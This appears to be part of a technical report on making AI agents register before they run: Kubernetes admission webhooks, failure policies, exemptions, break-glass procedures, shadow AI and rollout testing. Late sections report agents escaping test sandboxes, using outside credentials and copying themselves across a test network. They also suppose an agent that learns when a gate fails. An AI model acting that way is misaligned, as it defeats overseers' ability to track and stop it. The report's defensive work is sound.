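The Gatekeeper defaults come from OPA Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior*. They appear to be current, since Chainguard's *gatekeeper*, a copy of the installation settings from May 2026, still has "Ignore", as does Red Hat's documentation for version 3.20 and later. Kyverno's default changes to "Ignore" if an administrator turns off its automatic management of webhooks. The GKE message is in Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*.

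Gatekeeper relies on a later audit to find whatever got in while its webhook was down. The audit runs every 60 seconds by default, so it has a two-in-three chance of catching a 40-second subagent before it finishes. But by default it also reports at most 20 violations per rule, so five audits would list at most 100 of the 15,000 subagents. If the audit needs the registry too, it can't identify any of them until the outage ends.

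For webhooks that change requests, however, Kubernetes advises failing open and using a validating check to refuse anything that doesn't comply. If the company had a webhook that filled in missing execution IDs and it failed, pods that already had an ID would still start, and the validating check would refuse the rest.

### How a policy check took down a cluster

Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes an outage in a cluster that many teams used to test their applications. Jetstack, the Kubernetes consultancy that ran the cluster, had added a webhook for Open Policy Agent, the policy engine on which Gatekeeper is built, to enforce custom rules.

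The trouble began during an upgrade of the cluster's control servers on GKE. The first server upgraded normally. The second had to update a ConfigMap in `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's own components, while starting. The API server sent that update to the webhook, which didn't respond, and the update timed out. As a result, the second server failed its health check and kept restarting, which stopped the upgrade.

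The API server was now available only intermittently, so the nodes couldn't reliably report that they were healthy. GKE's automatic repair treated them as broken and kept destroying and recreating them, which cut off every team's applications. Jetstack found the cause with Google's help and restored the cluster by deleting the webhook's configuration.

None of Jetstack's rules concerned that ConfigMap. Afterwards, Jetstack limited the webhook to the namespaces developers used and the two resource types its rules covered. It also added a check that restarts the policy engine if it stops responding. A registration gate that covers only pods in agent namespaces wouldn't have received the update, so narrowing the scope would have helped more than changing the failure policy. Failing open only partly fixes a slow webhook, because each request still waits for the timeout. According to OPA Gatekeeper,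 if this timeout is longer than the limit for the whole request, the request fails before the failure policy can apply.

Jetstack had performed the same upgrade on another test environment earlier that day, so one successful upgrade is weak evidence that a gate is safe.

### When the gate blocks its own repair

Suppose the node running the company's webhook fails. Kubernetes tries to start the webhook's pod on another node, but creating a pod requires the webhook's approval. If the webhook is set to fail closed, the replacement can't start, and neither can anything else the webhook covers.

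The dependency can be less direct. Kubernetes warns about two webhooks that check each other's pods and a webhook that checks the networking add-on it needs to receive requests. OPA Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* gives the example of a cluster that has lost all its nodes. Adding a node requires the webhook's approval, but the webhook needs a node to run on.

An upgrade can create a circular dependency in a cluster that has worked for years. *Kyverno killed my API Server. Again* (zwindler, 2026) describes a team that upgraded a staging cluster from Kubernetes 1.32 to 1.34. When the new version's API server first starts, it creates an object describing the cluster's internal network addresses. Kyverno, set to fail closed, had to approve that object, but the API server couldn't reach Kyverno until the network was working, and the network needed the object.

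The team couldn't use its usual emergency procedure, which was to log in with a special account and delete Kyverno's webhook, because that required a working API server. A colleague instead used separate access to the machine to turn off validating webhooks in the API server's startup settings. The permanent fix was to exclude two types of network resource from Kyverno's checks. A company that protects its webhook from deletion, as described earlier, also blocks the usual repair, so its operators need a tested way to access the API server's files.

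The standard way to break the loop is to exempt the namespace where the webhook runs. If the registry and its database run in the same cluster, they need an exemption too. But anyone who can create pods in an exempt namespace can start an unregistered agent there. The company can narrow this gap with a built-in CEL policy that admits only a fixed list of image digests to that namespace. The policy works even when the webhook and the registry are down, and the list changes only when the company updates the components that run there.

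### Choosing by type of workload

Kubernetes' security group argues for failing closed in *Securing Admission Controllers*, because otherwise an attacker could bypass a control by disabling it. This argument is strong when agents can do serious harm. An attacker can get past a gate that fails open by overloading it, and an orchestrator that starts 50 subagents a second could overload it by accident.

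The case for failing open is that a gate that fails closed makes the cluster only as reliable as the gate. Styra, the company that created Open Policy Agent, advises in *Fail Open Mitigation* that webhooks covering all resources should not fail closed. It recommends monitoring for whatever got in and cleaning it up manually. That works for a long-lived deployment but not for a subagent that runs for 40 seconds. The advice is also about webhooks that cover all resources, whereas a registration gate can cover only some of them.

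After an outage in June 2025, Google similarly planned to restructure the service that checks API requests so that requests could continue when a check failed. Its incident report, republished by its customer Ventrata as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a faulty policy that spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the service. The new feature behind the crash checked quotas. Letting customers exceed a quota for an hour does far less harm than a global outage, but it isn't comparable to letting an unregistered agent run with access to payments.

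The hypothetical costs used earlier for web-reading and order-placing subagents show how much the workload matters. If at most 20 order-placing subagents run at once, they account for about 150 of the 15,000 starts in five minutes, and web readers account for the rest.

| Workload | Cost of failing closed for five minutes | Cost of failing open | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-reading subagents | 14,850 × $0.10 = $1,485 | About $495, even if every one is unregistered and harmful | Open |
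| Order-placing subagents | 150 × $20 = $3,000 | $2,000 for each harmful run | Closed, if two or more harmful runs are likely |
| Long-running agents that start ten times a day | Usually nothing, because few outages coincide with a start | Hours of unrecorded activity | Closed |
| Coding agents on laptops | About nine developers wait to start a session | Unrecorded access to source code | Closed for short outages |
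| The gate, the registry and cluster networking | The cluster may be unable to recover | An unguarded area | Exempt, with a separate check |

The choice between failing open and failing closed in the order-placing row is closer than it looks. If harmful unregistered runs are rare and nobody causes outages on purpose, failing open would usually lead to smaller losses. The reason to fail closed is that an attacker, or an agent that has learned how the gate behaves, can choose to act during an outage.

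The security group suggests the same kind of split, where critical controls fail closed and others fail open. The company could put the two kinds of subagent in separate namespaces and give each namespace its own webhook settings. Someone could still start an order-placing agent in the namespace that fails open, so nothing in that namespace should be able to get credentials for the order tool.

A reserve of the single-use permits described earlier makes the choice less urgent. With 150 permits, order-placing subagents could keep starting throughout a five-minute outage. Covering the web readers the same way would take almost 15,000, which would leave many unused permits available during a shutdown.

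### Exemptions that end

An exemption is a decision not to apply the gate to something, even when the gate is working. The company will probably need four kinds:

| Exemption | Why the company needs it | What it opens | Compensating check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System namespaces | The cluster must be able to repair itself | Any pod there starts unregistered | A fixed list of images, and very few people who can create pods |
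| Named identities | Some system accounts must work without the gate | Anything that can use the account skips the check | An alarm when the account starts an unfamiliar program |
| Resource types | The gate has no reason to check network settings, for example | A type that can start a workload may slip in | A review of the list at every upgrade |
| Legacy workloads | Some agents are older than the gate, and their replacements need to start | Old agents stay outside the rules | A record that somebody writes by hand, tied to one image digest |

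By default, Kyverno skips requests from all service accounts in `kube-system`. In many clusters, the controllers that create pods for deployments and jobs use accounts in that namespace. A company that uses Kyverno to check pods should test whether this exemption lets an unregistered deployment run.

Each exemption needs an end date and an owner who can explain it. Without an end date, an exemption tends to outlast its purpose. Google's Policy Controller, a managed version of Gatekeeper, exempts a namespace by adding a label to it. According to Google Cloud's *Exclude namespaces from Policy Controller*, the label stays even if an administrator later removes the namespace from the list of those that may be exempted, so the administrator has to delete the label too.

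Exemptions should be as narrow as possible. The *Kyverno Policy Exception Guide* for Big Bang, a US Defense Department software platform, tells teams to fix the workload if they can. If they can't, they must discuss the exception with their security team and make it as specific as possible. Big Bang's configuration files also have a place for a written justification beside each exempt namespace.

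Kyverno can store an exception as a separate object, so the company doesn't have to edit the rule. Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions* describes a team that needs to run a forbidden tool for a limited time. Workloads covered by an exception appear as "skip" in Kyverno's reports, which makes the exceptions easy to count. The feature is off by default, and an administrator who turns it on can restrict exceptions to one namespace. Kyverno can also delete objects that carry an expiry label, so the company could add one to an exception to end it automatically.

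Gatekeeper still audits exempt namespaces unless an administrator also excludes them from the audit, as OPA Gatekeeper's *Exempting Namespaces* explains. The audit is a useful compensating check for long-lived agents. The same rules on owners, dates and checks should apply to exemptions from the company's cloud policies, including those in Azure.

### Break-glass access

Sometimes a legitimate agent has to start even though the gate blocks it. Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, is a controlled way to allow this.

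Google's Binary Authorization has a simple form of emergency access. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that a developer can add a particular label to a pod to make GKE admit an image it would otherwise block. GKE always records this in the audit log. On Cloud Run, the user must also give a reason, according to Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* describes how Google's security monitoring can raise a finding that lists the account, pod and namespace.

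The label makes emergencies easy to handle, but unless another rule restricts it, anyone who can create a pod can add it, including an agent with that permission. A better model for registration is an example in Kubernetes' documentation, where the API server skips a webhook for users who hold a special "breakglass" permission. The API server makes this decision itself, so the exemption works even when the webhook is down. However, someone who holds the permission permanently never has to pass the gate, so the company should grant it only for the length of an emergency.

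The company could use this procedure:

1. The engineer on call names the agent, the reason, where it will run and for how long.
2. A second person from a short list approves. Nobody can approve their own request, and no agent's account is on the list.
3. The engineer writes the agent's owner, location and stop method in a log outside the registry. If there is no time beforehand, this happens within 15 minutes of the start.
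4. A small service grants the permission for 30 minutes and alerts the security team.
5. The engineer starts the agent with an emergency execution ID and a time limit of its own, because withdrawing the permission later won't stop a running pod.
6. The service withdraws the permission after 30 minutes. Once the registry is back, it imports the record, and the operator stops any emergency agent that still lacks one.
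7. The next working day, someone who wasn't involved compares the log with the cluster's list of pods and asks whether the emergency was real.

The service that grants emergency access must not depend on the registry, or the procedure will fail when the company needs it. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, had this kind of problem when circular dependencies slowed its response to past outages (InfoQ, 2026). In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished revising its break-glass procedures, along with other work prompted by two global outages in late 2025.

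Finding a second approver may take ten minutes at night, so waiting out a five-minute outage is quicker. Two people also cannot approve 50 subagents a second, so in a long outage they can instead approve an exemption for one namespace, with an expiry time and a cap on how many agents may run there.

If the gate itself is broken, the engineer may have to remove it. OPA Gatekeeper's *Emergency Recovery* describes doing this by deleting the webhook's configuration, which turns off every Gatekeeper rule. The company should therefore give the registration gate its own webhook configuration, so that deleting it leaves other security rules in place. In SUSE's *Emergency disable*, the engineer stops the policy controller before deleting its webhooks. After putting the gate back, the company has to compare every running pod with the registry, as it would after restoring the cluster from a backup.

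A registry also needs protection from overload while it recovers from an outage. In Google's 2025 outage, engineers switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because restarting servers overloaded the database they all needed. Google has since planned to make clients wait for random, increasing intervals between attempts. The company's launcher should do the same when it retries refused starts.

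### Stopping agents while the registry is down

An outage that prevents new agents from starting doesn't stop those already running. BTW Media points out that during the Google outage, existing virtual machines and similar resources kept running while requests to many management services failed, including the one that controls permissions. An operator might therefore have been unable to stop an agent by removing its permissions.

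If the company's gate fails open, the registry is least useful when the operator needs it. Two minutes into the outage, nearly all the running subagents will have started since it began, and those subagents will have no record. The operator therefore needs ways to stop agents without first looking up their IDs.

In the cluster, the operator can stop the orchestrator and then delete every pod in the agent namespaces. The registration gate must not check delete requests, because if it did and failed closed, an outage would prevent the operator from deleting the agents. Gatekeeper doesn't check deletions by default, but administrators can turn that check on. Reducing a deployment to zero copies is an update, so the gate shouldn't require a registry lookup for that either.

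During a registry outage, the operator can still cut agents off at the model gateway by raising the generation number, provided that the gates can read the number and the operator can change it without the registry. Until the operator raises it, the gateway can keep serving executions whose IDs it already holds in memory and refuse unfamiliar ones, so registered agents can finish their work if the outage is short. If the company wants subagents that started without a record to work, they will need temporary credentials, which should become invalid when the generation number changes.

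For agents elsewhere, the registry can export its list every minute to a separate place where operators can read it. The copy would miss most 40-second subagents but would include the orchestrator and nearly all long-running agents, with their locations and stop methods. The shutdown instructions and contact details should be kept there too. In its 2025 outage, Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also taken down its status page.

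Two people should have to approve starting an agent without the normal registration check, but an operator should be able to stop an agent alone. An operator who stops the wrong agent can usually restart it, whereas a harmful agent can keep acting while the operator waits for a second approval.

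## Agents on devices, accounts and compute the organisation does not manage

The gates described so far run on systems the example company controls, such as its cluster, cloud accounts or laptops. An employee can avoid them by signing up for an online agent with a personal email address and using it from a home computer. The company can't stop that agent from starting and may never learn that it exists, but it can withhold data and credentials from it.

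Shadow IT is hardware or software that staff use for work without the IT department's approval, and its AI form is called shadow AI. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) focuses on personal AI accounts, which fall outside an employer's identity systems and security controls. A team may also open a cloud account on a company card and run agents there. Other agents come built into software the company has already bought. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists AI features embedded in enterprise platforms among the things that make AI use harder for an organisation to see.

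Online agents leave the least evidence on the company's equipment. For example, GitHub's cloud coding agent edits files and runs tests on remote machines. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for agents on Windows laptops. Its scope excludes online agents and anything on a personal device.

### How common it is

Most surveys ask about AI tools in general, so they are only an indirect guide to unregistered agents. The largest academic one, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The consultancy KPMG partly funded the study, which a University of Melbourne team ran independently. According to the full report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), 70% of employees who use AI at work use free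 public tools, and 42% use tools from their employer. Some employers allow free tools, so the 70% includes approved use.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) gives a better idea of what people do without their employer's help. It reports a late 2024 survey, run with Denmark's national statistics office, of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor supplied tools or training, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work, and roughly 7% used one daily.

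Commercial surveys are more recent. The computer maker Lenovo sponsored a survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations in 12 countries, run in December 2025 and January 2026. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that up to a third used AI without IT oversight. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that the security vendor BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US. TechIntelPro reports that, in that survey, 51% connected unapproved AI tools to other work systems without IT approval. This figure is the most relevant to agents because a connected tool may be able to act on company systems.

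Fortune (2025) reported a much higher figure from an MIT study, which found that employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools. This figure is a share of companies, so a firm where a few employees use such tools counts as much as one where everyone does. The study drew on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders.

### Why people go outside

Canale and Soulis trace shadow IT partly to business units that need tools faster than a central IT department can supply them. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, 52% said their employer provided no AI tools or only free public ones, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that approved tools often fall short of what employees need. In the BlackFog survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT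 oversight if no approved option existed. An employee whose request IT has refused, or left unanswered for six weeks, may well find it acceptable too.

Many of these employees believe they have permission. In August 2025 the news site Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed adults in the US, and 59% said they used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. According to MarketingProfs, 57% said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. A rule that tells staff to ask their manager would therefore lead to many approvals that the organisation has no record of.

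### Whether a stricter gate makes it worse

Canale and Soulis claim that blocking agents without being able to see them pushes people towards less visible channels, but don't test this. The Melbourne survey offers some support. Among employees whose employers had banned generative AI, 67% had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools. The share was 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy.

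This doesn't show that bans cause uploads. Employers with more sensitive information are probably more likely to ban AI, and their staff have more of it to upload. The percentages also appear to cover only employees who use AI, which would leave out anyone who obeyed a ban. Only about 6% of employees reported a ban.

Bello and Hastings conclude from a model that prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline. The model assumes this result, because it treats prohibition as a written policy with no technical controls and reduces risk only as an organisation adds such controls. It also doesn't include employees who change tools in response to a gate.

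Other evidence suggests that restrictions do hold people back. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), which reports an earlier Danish survey of 18,000 workers, found that employer restrictions often hindered use. In the Melbourne survey, 14% of employees who never used AI at work said one reason was that their employer didn't approve or allow it. In the 2026 Danish study, chatbot use was 93% where employers encouraged it and supplied both tools and training, compared with about 40% where they did none of this. Some of that gap may exist because employers encourage chatbots where they suit the work.

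Restrictions probably reduce total use and hide part of what remains, but none of these studies measures unregistered use before and after a gate. Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on how much more harm hidden use does than visible use. Suppose 100 employees would run unregistered agents on company laptops, where discovery can find them. If a gate makes 60 of them stop and 40 move to personal computers, it reduces harm only if a hidden agent does less than 2.5 times as much harm as a visible one.

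### Gates that don't need control of the machine

Suppose an analyst at the example company signs up for an online agent to process supplier invoices. If the agent tries to connect to the analyst's work mailbox, the company's identity service can block it because the agent has no record. Employees can often grant such access themselves, so the company has to turn that option off and review the connections they have already approved. If the agent tries to query the order database, the database can require a credential that the company issues only to registered executions.

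The analyst could instead give the agent a password, or let it use a signed-in browser. The agent's requests would then look like the analyst's own. The company can make this harder by allowing access to sensitive data only from managed laptops, where its other controls apply.

The analyst could also download the invoices and upload them to the agent by hand. Bello and Hastings point out that access limits reduce the information people can copy into personal AI accounts, though they don't control the accounts themselves. If the analyst can open only the 200 invoices they are working on, they can't give the agent the company's other 40,000.

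| Measure | What it does | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered identity for company data | Stops unknown agents from connecting to mail, files and databases | Agents that use an employee's login; data that people copy by hand |
| Withheld credentials | Keeps company model and tool keys from unregistered agents | Personal model accounts; old keys that nobody has cancelled |
| Purchasing rules | Catch paid services and cloud accounts on company cards | Free tools, and tools that employees pay for themselves |
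| Contract terms with software suppliers | Keep built-in agents off until someone registers them | Suppliers that won't agree; features that nobody notices |
| A fast approved route | Removes delay as a reason to go outside | Requests the company would refuse; staff who want to hide their use |

Under a purchasing rule, the finance team refuses to pay for an AI service or cloud account without a registration ID. Card statements can also reveal unregistered accounts, and the company can move any cloud accounts among them into its own organisation, where its rules on creating resources apply. These checks miss most personal use. In the Melbourne survey, 18% of employees who used AI at work used paid public tools, far fewer than used free ones.

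A fast approval process is probably the most useful measure because it gives people less reason to run agents on systems the organisation does not manage. The organisation could automatically approve agents that read only public information, and promise an answer within a day on anything that needs human review. When it refuses a request, it should suggest an approved tool that can do the same job.

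Even instant approval won't persuade everyone to register their agents. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of employees admitted to using AI in non-transparent ways, such as presenting its output as their own work. These employees have a reason to avoid any registry their manager can read. The company should therefore promise not to use registry records to judge staff performance, and keep that promise.

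### Agents that leave their assigned environment

An agent can also create unmanaged executions without any employee deciding to. Canale and Soulis note that agents install packages, write scripts and schedule tasks with their user's rights. Some of these scripts call a model and could create more.

Their model of this process starts with X(t), the number of unapproved tools and scripts in month t. A(t) employees use unapproved agents, and each creates ρ new items a month. The organisation retires a share δ of all items each month. A share φ of the items are themselves agents, each of which creates σ more a month. Then

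X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t).

If σφ is greater than δ, the number of items grows exponentially. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, σφ is 0.10, so if the organisation retires 5% of items a month, the number eventually doubles about every 14 months. If it retires 15%, the number settles at 10 per employee, or 5,000 in a company of 500 people. They chose these values to show how the process works and know of no measurement of σ. The model is a good reason to look for what agents leave behind, but it can't predict how much there will be.

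AI developers have seen more serious cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December Reuters report citing Bloomberg. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over alleged cyberattacks, including the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

Newer models may do this less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's November tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The rate should be much lower in a properly secured environment, but even rare events happen often in a large fleet. If one subagent in a million did this, the example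 company would have a case about every five and a half hours at peak.

A model may also be able to copy itself. Blycha and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a test network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivial to break into, so the result is little evidence that the model could get past real defences. A copy on somebody else's machine would have no record, and the company's stop methods wouldn't reach it.

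The company can reduce these risks by denying agents payment cards and the right to open accounts, and by restricting their outbound connections. If credentials are short-lived, an escaped copy would soon lose access to company data. What the copy could do elsewhere would depend on whether other organisations dealt with it.

### Refusal by other organisations

Blycha and colleagues propose that organisations admit only registered agents, much as they already refuse to open accounts for unidentified customers. An organisation can adopt this rule on its own, because it only has to refuse unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised. If the example company's suppliers adopted the rule, the subagents that place the company's orders would have to present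 a registration that each supplier could check.

Cloud providers could require the same before renting out a machine, which would make it harder for an escaped agent to find somewhere to run. But a provider usually deals with an account and a payment card, and may not know whether a person or an agent is using them or what the rented machine will run. Chips that block unlicensed work would be a more direct check, but they have the drawbacks discussed earlier.

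Governments could also make registration a legal requirement. Blycha and colleagues compare this with companies, vehicles and ships, which must register before they can trade, use public roads or sail internationally. In their design, a registry links each agent to an identified person or company and to a statement of what the agent may do. Software checks each significant action against that statement before the agent takes it. A subagent gets an entry under its parent's and can't have more authority than the parent.

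They also review a proposal by Kevin Werbach, modelled on corporate law, with three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent an identifier. The next records its function, its permissions and who is responsible for it, in return for some legal protection. The highest adds a bond, which is money set aside in case the agent causes harm. The EU's AI Act more narrowly requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting those systems on the market. That database lists products, so it can't show what is running, and Blycha and colleagues think it probably leaves out most agents.

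"Register Before Run" argues that harm falls as the share of registered agents rises, and that governments should therefore require registration before unregistered agents become widespread. The paper does not measure the size of the effect, but a simulation is under way.

The benefit of registration checks may not rise in proportion to the share of companies that adopt them. A bank that refuses unregistered agents protects its own accounts immediately, whatever other banks do. But an agent looking for computing power needs only one willing provider. If each of ten providers independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten would refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Checks by compute providers might therefore achieve little until nearly all of them took part.

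### Cost, privacy and evasion

Registration across organisations would take far more resources than a registry inside one company. Under the design by Blycha and colleagues, the example company's orchestrator would add up to 180,000 subagent entries an hour, and every significant action would need a check. They have not yet published figures for the delay these checks would add or the volume the system could handle. A bond would be a heavier burden for a hobbyist than for a large company, which is an argument for Werbach's lower levels.

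A public register could reveal who uses agents and for what. Blycha and colleagues would keep names and the content of agreements out of the public record and let only the parties involved see the full history. But somebody must be able to connect each agent to a responsible person, or registration would serve no purpose. Whoever holds the records that make this connection would be an attractive target for thieves, and a government could use those records to monitor its critics.

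Evasion is the hardest objection to answer. Blycha and colleagues accept that someone with the means and motive can still run agents outside the system, and claim only that refusing unregistered agents makes this harder. An agent can also use a website meant for people that does not check registration. A criminal could register a harmful agent through a shell company. Legal registration would therefore do much more to identify the owners of carelessly run agents than to stop people who intend harm.

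## Putting the requirement into force and testing it

The example company can require registration inside its own boundary without waiting for a law. But if it turned on every gate on the same day, it would block every agent that nobody had registered yet, including some that its customers depend on. A safer order is:

1. List every start path inside the boundary.
2. Register the agents that already run.
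3. Observe. Each gate logs the requests it would refuse, but lets them through.
4. Warn. The gate still refuses nothing, but the people responsible hear what it would have refused.
5. Enforce in one area at a time, starting where a mistake would cost least.
6. Remove the temporary exemptions and repeat the tests.

### Agents that were running before the gate

Kubernetes applies admission control to requests to create, update or delete objects. Keeping an existing pod running requires no such request, so pods that started before the company turned on the gate keep running.

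The gate can disrupt an unregistered deployment long after enforcement begins. Suppose the deployment has three pods and a node fails six weeks later. The controller requests a replacement pod, and the gate blocks it. The next upgrade may remove the other two pods, and by then few people will suspect the gate. The company should find such deployments before it enforces the rule, register them, and restart each one during working hours.

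A policy engine can help with the search. According to *Policy Reports*, Kyverno's background scans check existing resources, including those older than the policy. They never block or delete anything, even if the policy denies new requests. The scans have no information about who originally requested a pod, so they can't run a policy that checks the requester's identity. The company's webhook checks that identity, so the scan needs a second, simpler policy that checks only the pod.

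Kubernetes can check existing pods against its built-in pod security rules. According to *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels*, when an administrator changes a namespace's enforcement level, the API server tests every pod already there and returns violations as warnings. The administrator can do this as a dry run, without changing the level. This check doesn't cover registration, so the company would have to write its own script to compare existing pods with the registry.

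An agent that is already running when its record is written has not met the requirement that registration precede execution. The company should mark the record "registered after start" and set a date for restarting the agent through the gate. Old subagents finish within minutes, but without a restart date, a virtual machine could keep running this way for years.

### Observing and warning

Gatekeeper can apply new rules in dry-run or warning mode. In dry-run mode, it lists violations in the rule's status, but the list comes from periodic audits, which miss many subagents that run for only 40 seconds. Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* describes a separate option that logs every failed check, including those in both modes. The company should turn on this option before the trial.

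The trial should also run for at least a full month, because a two-week trial has about an even chance of missing a job that runs once a month. If the trial is shorter, the company should check its schedules separately.

Kubernetes sends warnings to the client that made the request. That client is the launcher for a subagent and a controller for a deployment's pods, so no person sees the warnings. The company should send each team a daily list of what the gate would have refused in its namespaces.

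Switching from auditing to denying can make the company's progress look better than it is. Kyverno's reports cover only resources that exist, so they omit refused pods. The number of reported failures will therefore fall even if developers submit as many unregistered pods as before. Metrics and event logs show the refusals.

### Google's sequence for Agent Gateway

Google's tutorial shows a complete rollout for Agent Gateway, which checks agents' calls to models and tools:

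1. Dry-run mode: the administrator creates the gateway and an authorisation extension, the setting that connects it to the service that decides on each call. The service logs its decisions without blocking anything. Google starts here because an agent that sends its calls to an unfinished gateway fails to start.
2. Registration of all services: some agents and tools enter the registry automatically. The administrator registers the rest, using a script for common Google addresses.
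3. Access rules: the administrator gives the agents permission to reach registered destinations, sends the agent test questions and reads the logs.
4. Enforcement: the administrator creates a second extension without the dry-run setting and switches the gateway to it.

The dry-run extension sets `failOpen: true`, so calls go through if the deciding service doesn't answer within a second. The enforcing extension sets `failOpen: false`, so the gateway refuses those calls. Switching from dry run to enforcement therefore also means that an outage of the deciding service, which had no effect during the trial, will block every call.

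The dry-run example in Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* already sets `failOpen: false`. With that setting, an outage could block real work during a trial that is meant to block nothing, but the company would learn how its agents cope. The company would do better to use that example in a test environment and the tutorial's version in production.

Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends a different order, with identities, registration and access rules first and the gateway last. The administrator can then produce a report of calls that "would have been blocked" before enforcing anything. Either order works, because in both, registration and access rules are in place before enforcement starts. The guide also mentions a limited preview for Kubernetes clusters outside Google Cloud, which might eventually let the company's own subagents use this gateway.

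The tutorial's final check is weak because a gateway that allowed every call would also pass it. The administrator asks the agent another question and confirms that the log contains no refusals. The company should also send a call to an unregistered destination and confirm that it fails. It could also add a deny rule for unregistered destinations, which would override any rule that allows such calls. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* lists registration among the conditions a rule can test.

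### Enforcing by area

Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* divides an organisation's resources into tiers by region, from Tier 5, the least critical, to Tier 0. The administrator first audits the least critical tier, then adds the others one at a time. Automated tests halt the rollout if the results are unexpected. Once the audit covers every tier, the administrator returns to a single region, switches the rule to "deny" and expands again.

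In its instructions, Microsoft starts denying at Tier 0. This looks like a mistake, because it would expose the most critical systems first and because the sample code uses the same region as the first audit. The company should start both auditing and denying with the least critical tier.

In the cluster, the company could enforce the requirement first in a test namespace, then on the subagents that read the web, and then on those that place orders. A faulty rule would do less damage among the web-reading subagents, but the company shouldn't wait long to cover the order-placing ones, since they are the main reason for having a gate.

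For webhooks that modify requests, Kubernetes recommends starting with a failure policy of "Ignore" in a test namespace. This also suits a registration webhook, but someone must remember to change the setting to "Fail" for the order-placing subagents. To keep track of the rollout, the company can label each namespace for enforcement only after evaluating it. Kubernetes suggests this for pod security because one command can then list every namespace without the label.

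### Sending unregistered workloads down each path

The tester needs a harmless program that writes a line to a test log, waits a minute and exits. It has no model, tools or credentials. The tester sends it down every known start path in several versions:

| Version | Passing result |
|---|---|
| No execution ID | Refused |
| An invented ID | Refused |
| A genuine ID that belongs to another execution | Refused |
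| The ID of an expired or cancelled record | Refused |
| A valid record of its own | Starts |

The last version is necessary because a broken gate that refused everything would pass the other four. Where the model gateway is the only gate, as with subagents inside the orchestrator's process, the program will start, so the tester should have it attempt a model call, which must fail.

An error message doesn't prove that nothing ran, so the tester should check the test log and each machine's own list of running programs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report that they found none.

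### What 300 refusals prove

Suppose the tester sends 300 unregistered workloads and the gate refuses them all. If the gate admits a share p of such workloads and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3/300 = 1%.

With n trials and no admissions, the bound is about 3/n when n is above about 30. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 trials, which take ten minutes at 50 a second. If the gate admits even one workload, the company should fix the cause and restart the count.

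The hard part is making the trials independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 50 on each of six start paths, and trials on the same path always have the same result. The tester then has only six independent results, and the upper bound is about 39%.

*Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had a similar problem, because each child could receive several treatments. With no adverse events, there was no way to estimate how strongly one child's results were correlated, so the study calculated bounds for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the company's 300 trials would be equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and the bound would be about 22%. The tester can reduce the correlation by varying the machine, the API server, the requesting account and the time of day.

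The bound covers only the start paths on the list, however many trials the tester runs. Unlisted paths can be found only through discovery. The bound also applies only to the mix of workloads the tester sent, so it may not hold against an attacker, who would look for a kind that gets through.

### Outages, deletion, expiry and a full stop

In an outage drill, the company turns off the registry for five minutes at a quiet time. On another day it turns off the webhook, since the two failures can have different effects. Whether each type of agent starts should match what the company decided in advance. During the drill, an engineer starts one agent through the break-glass procedure and an operator stops another without using the registry. Afterwards, the company counts the executions that started without a record and checks that it can account for each one.

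In the deletion test, an administrator with full cluster rights tries to delete the registration policy, and then to change its binding from "Deny" to "Audit". Kubernetes publishes a file-based rule that blocks both actions on any policy or binding with a protective label. The rule reads the label on the old version of the object, so the administrator can't get around it by removing the label first. The tester can send these requests as dry runs, and should send them to every API server because each has its own files. Without file-based rules, the deletion will succeed. In that case, the tester actually deletes the policy in a test cluster and measures how quickly an alarm sounds and someone restores it.

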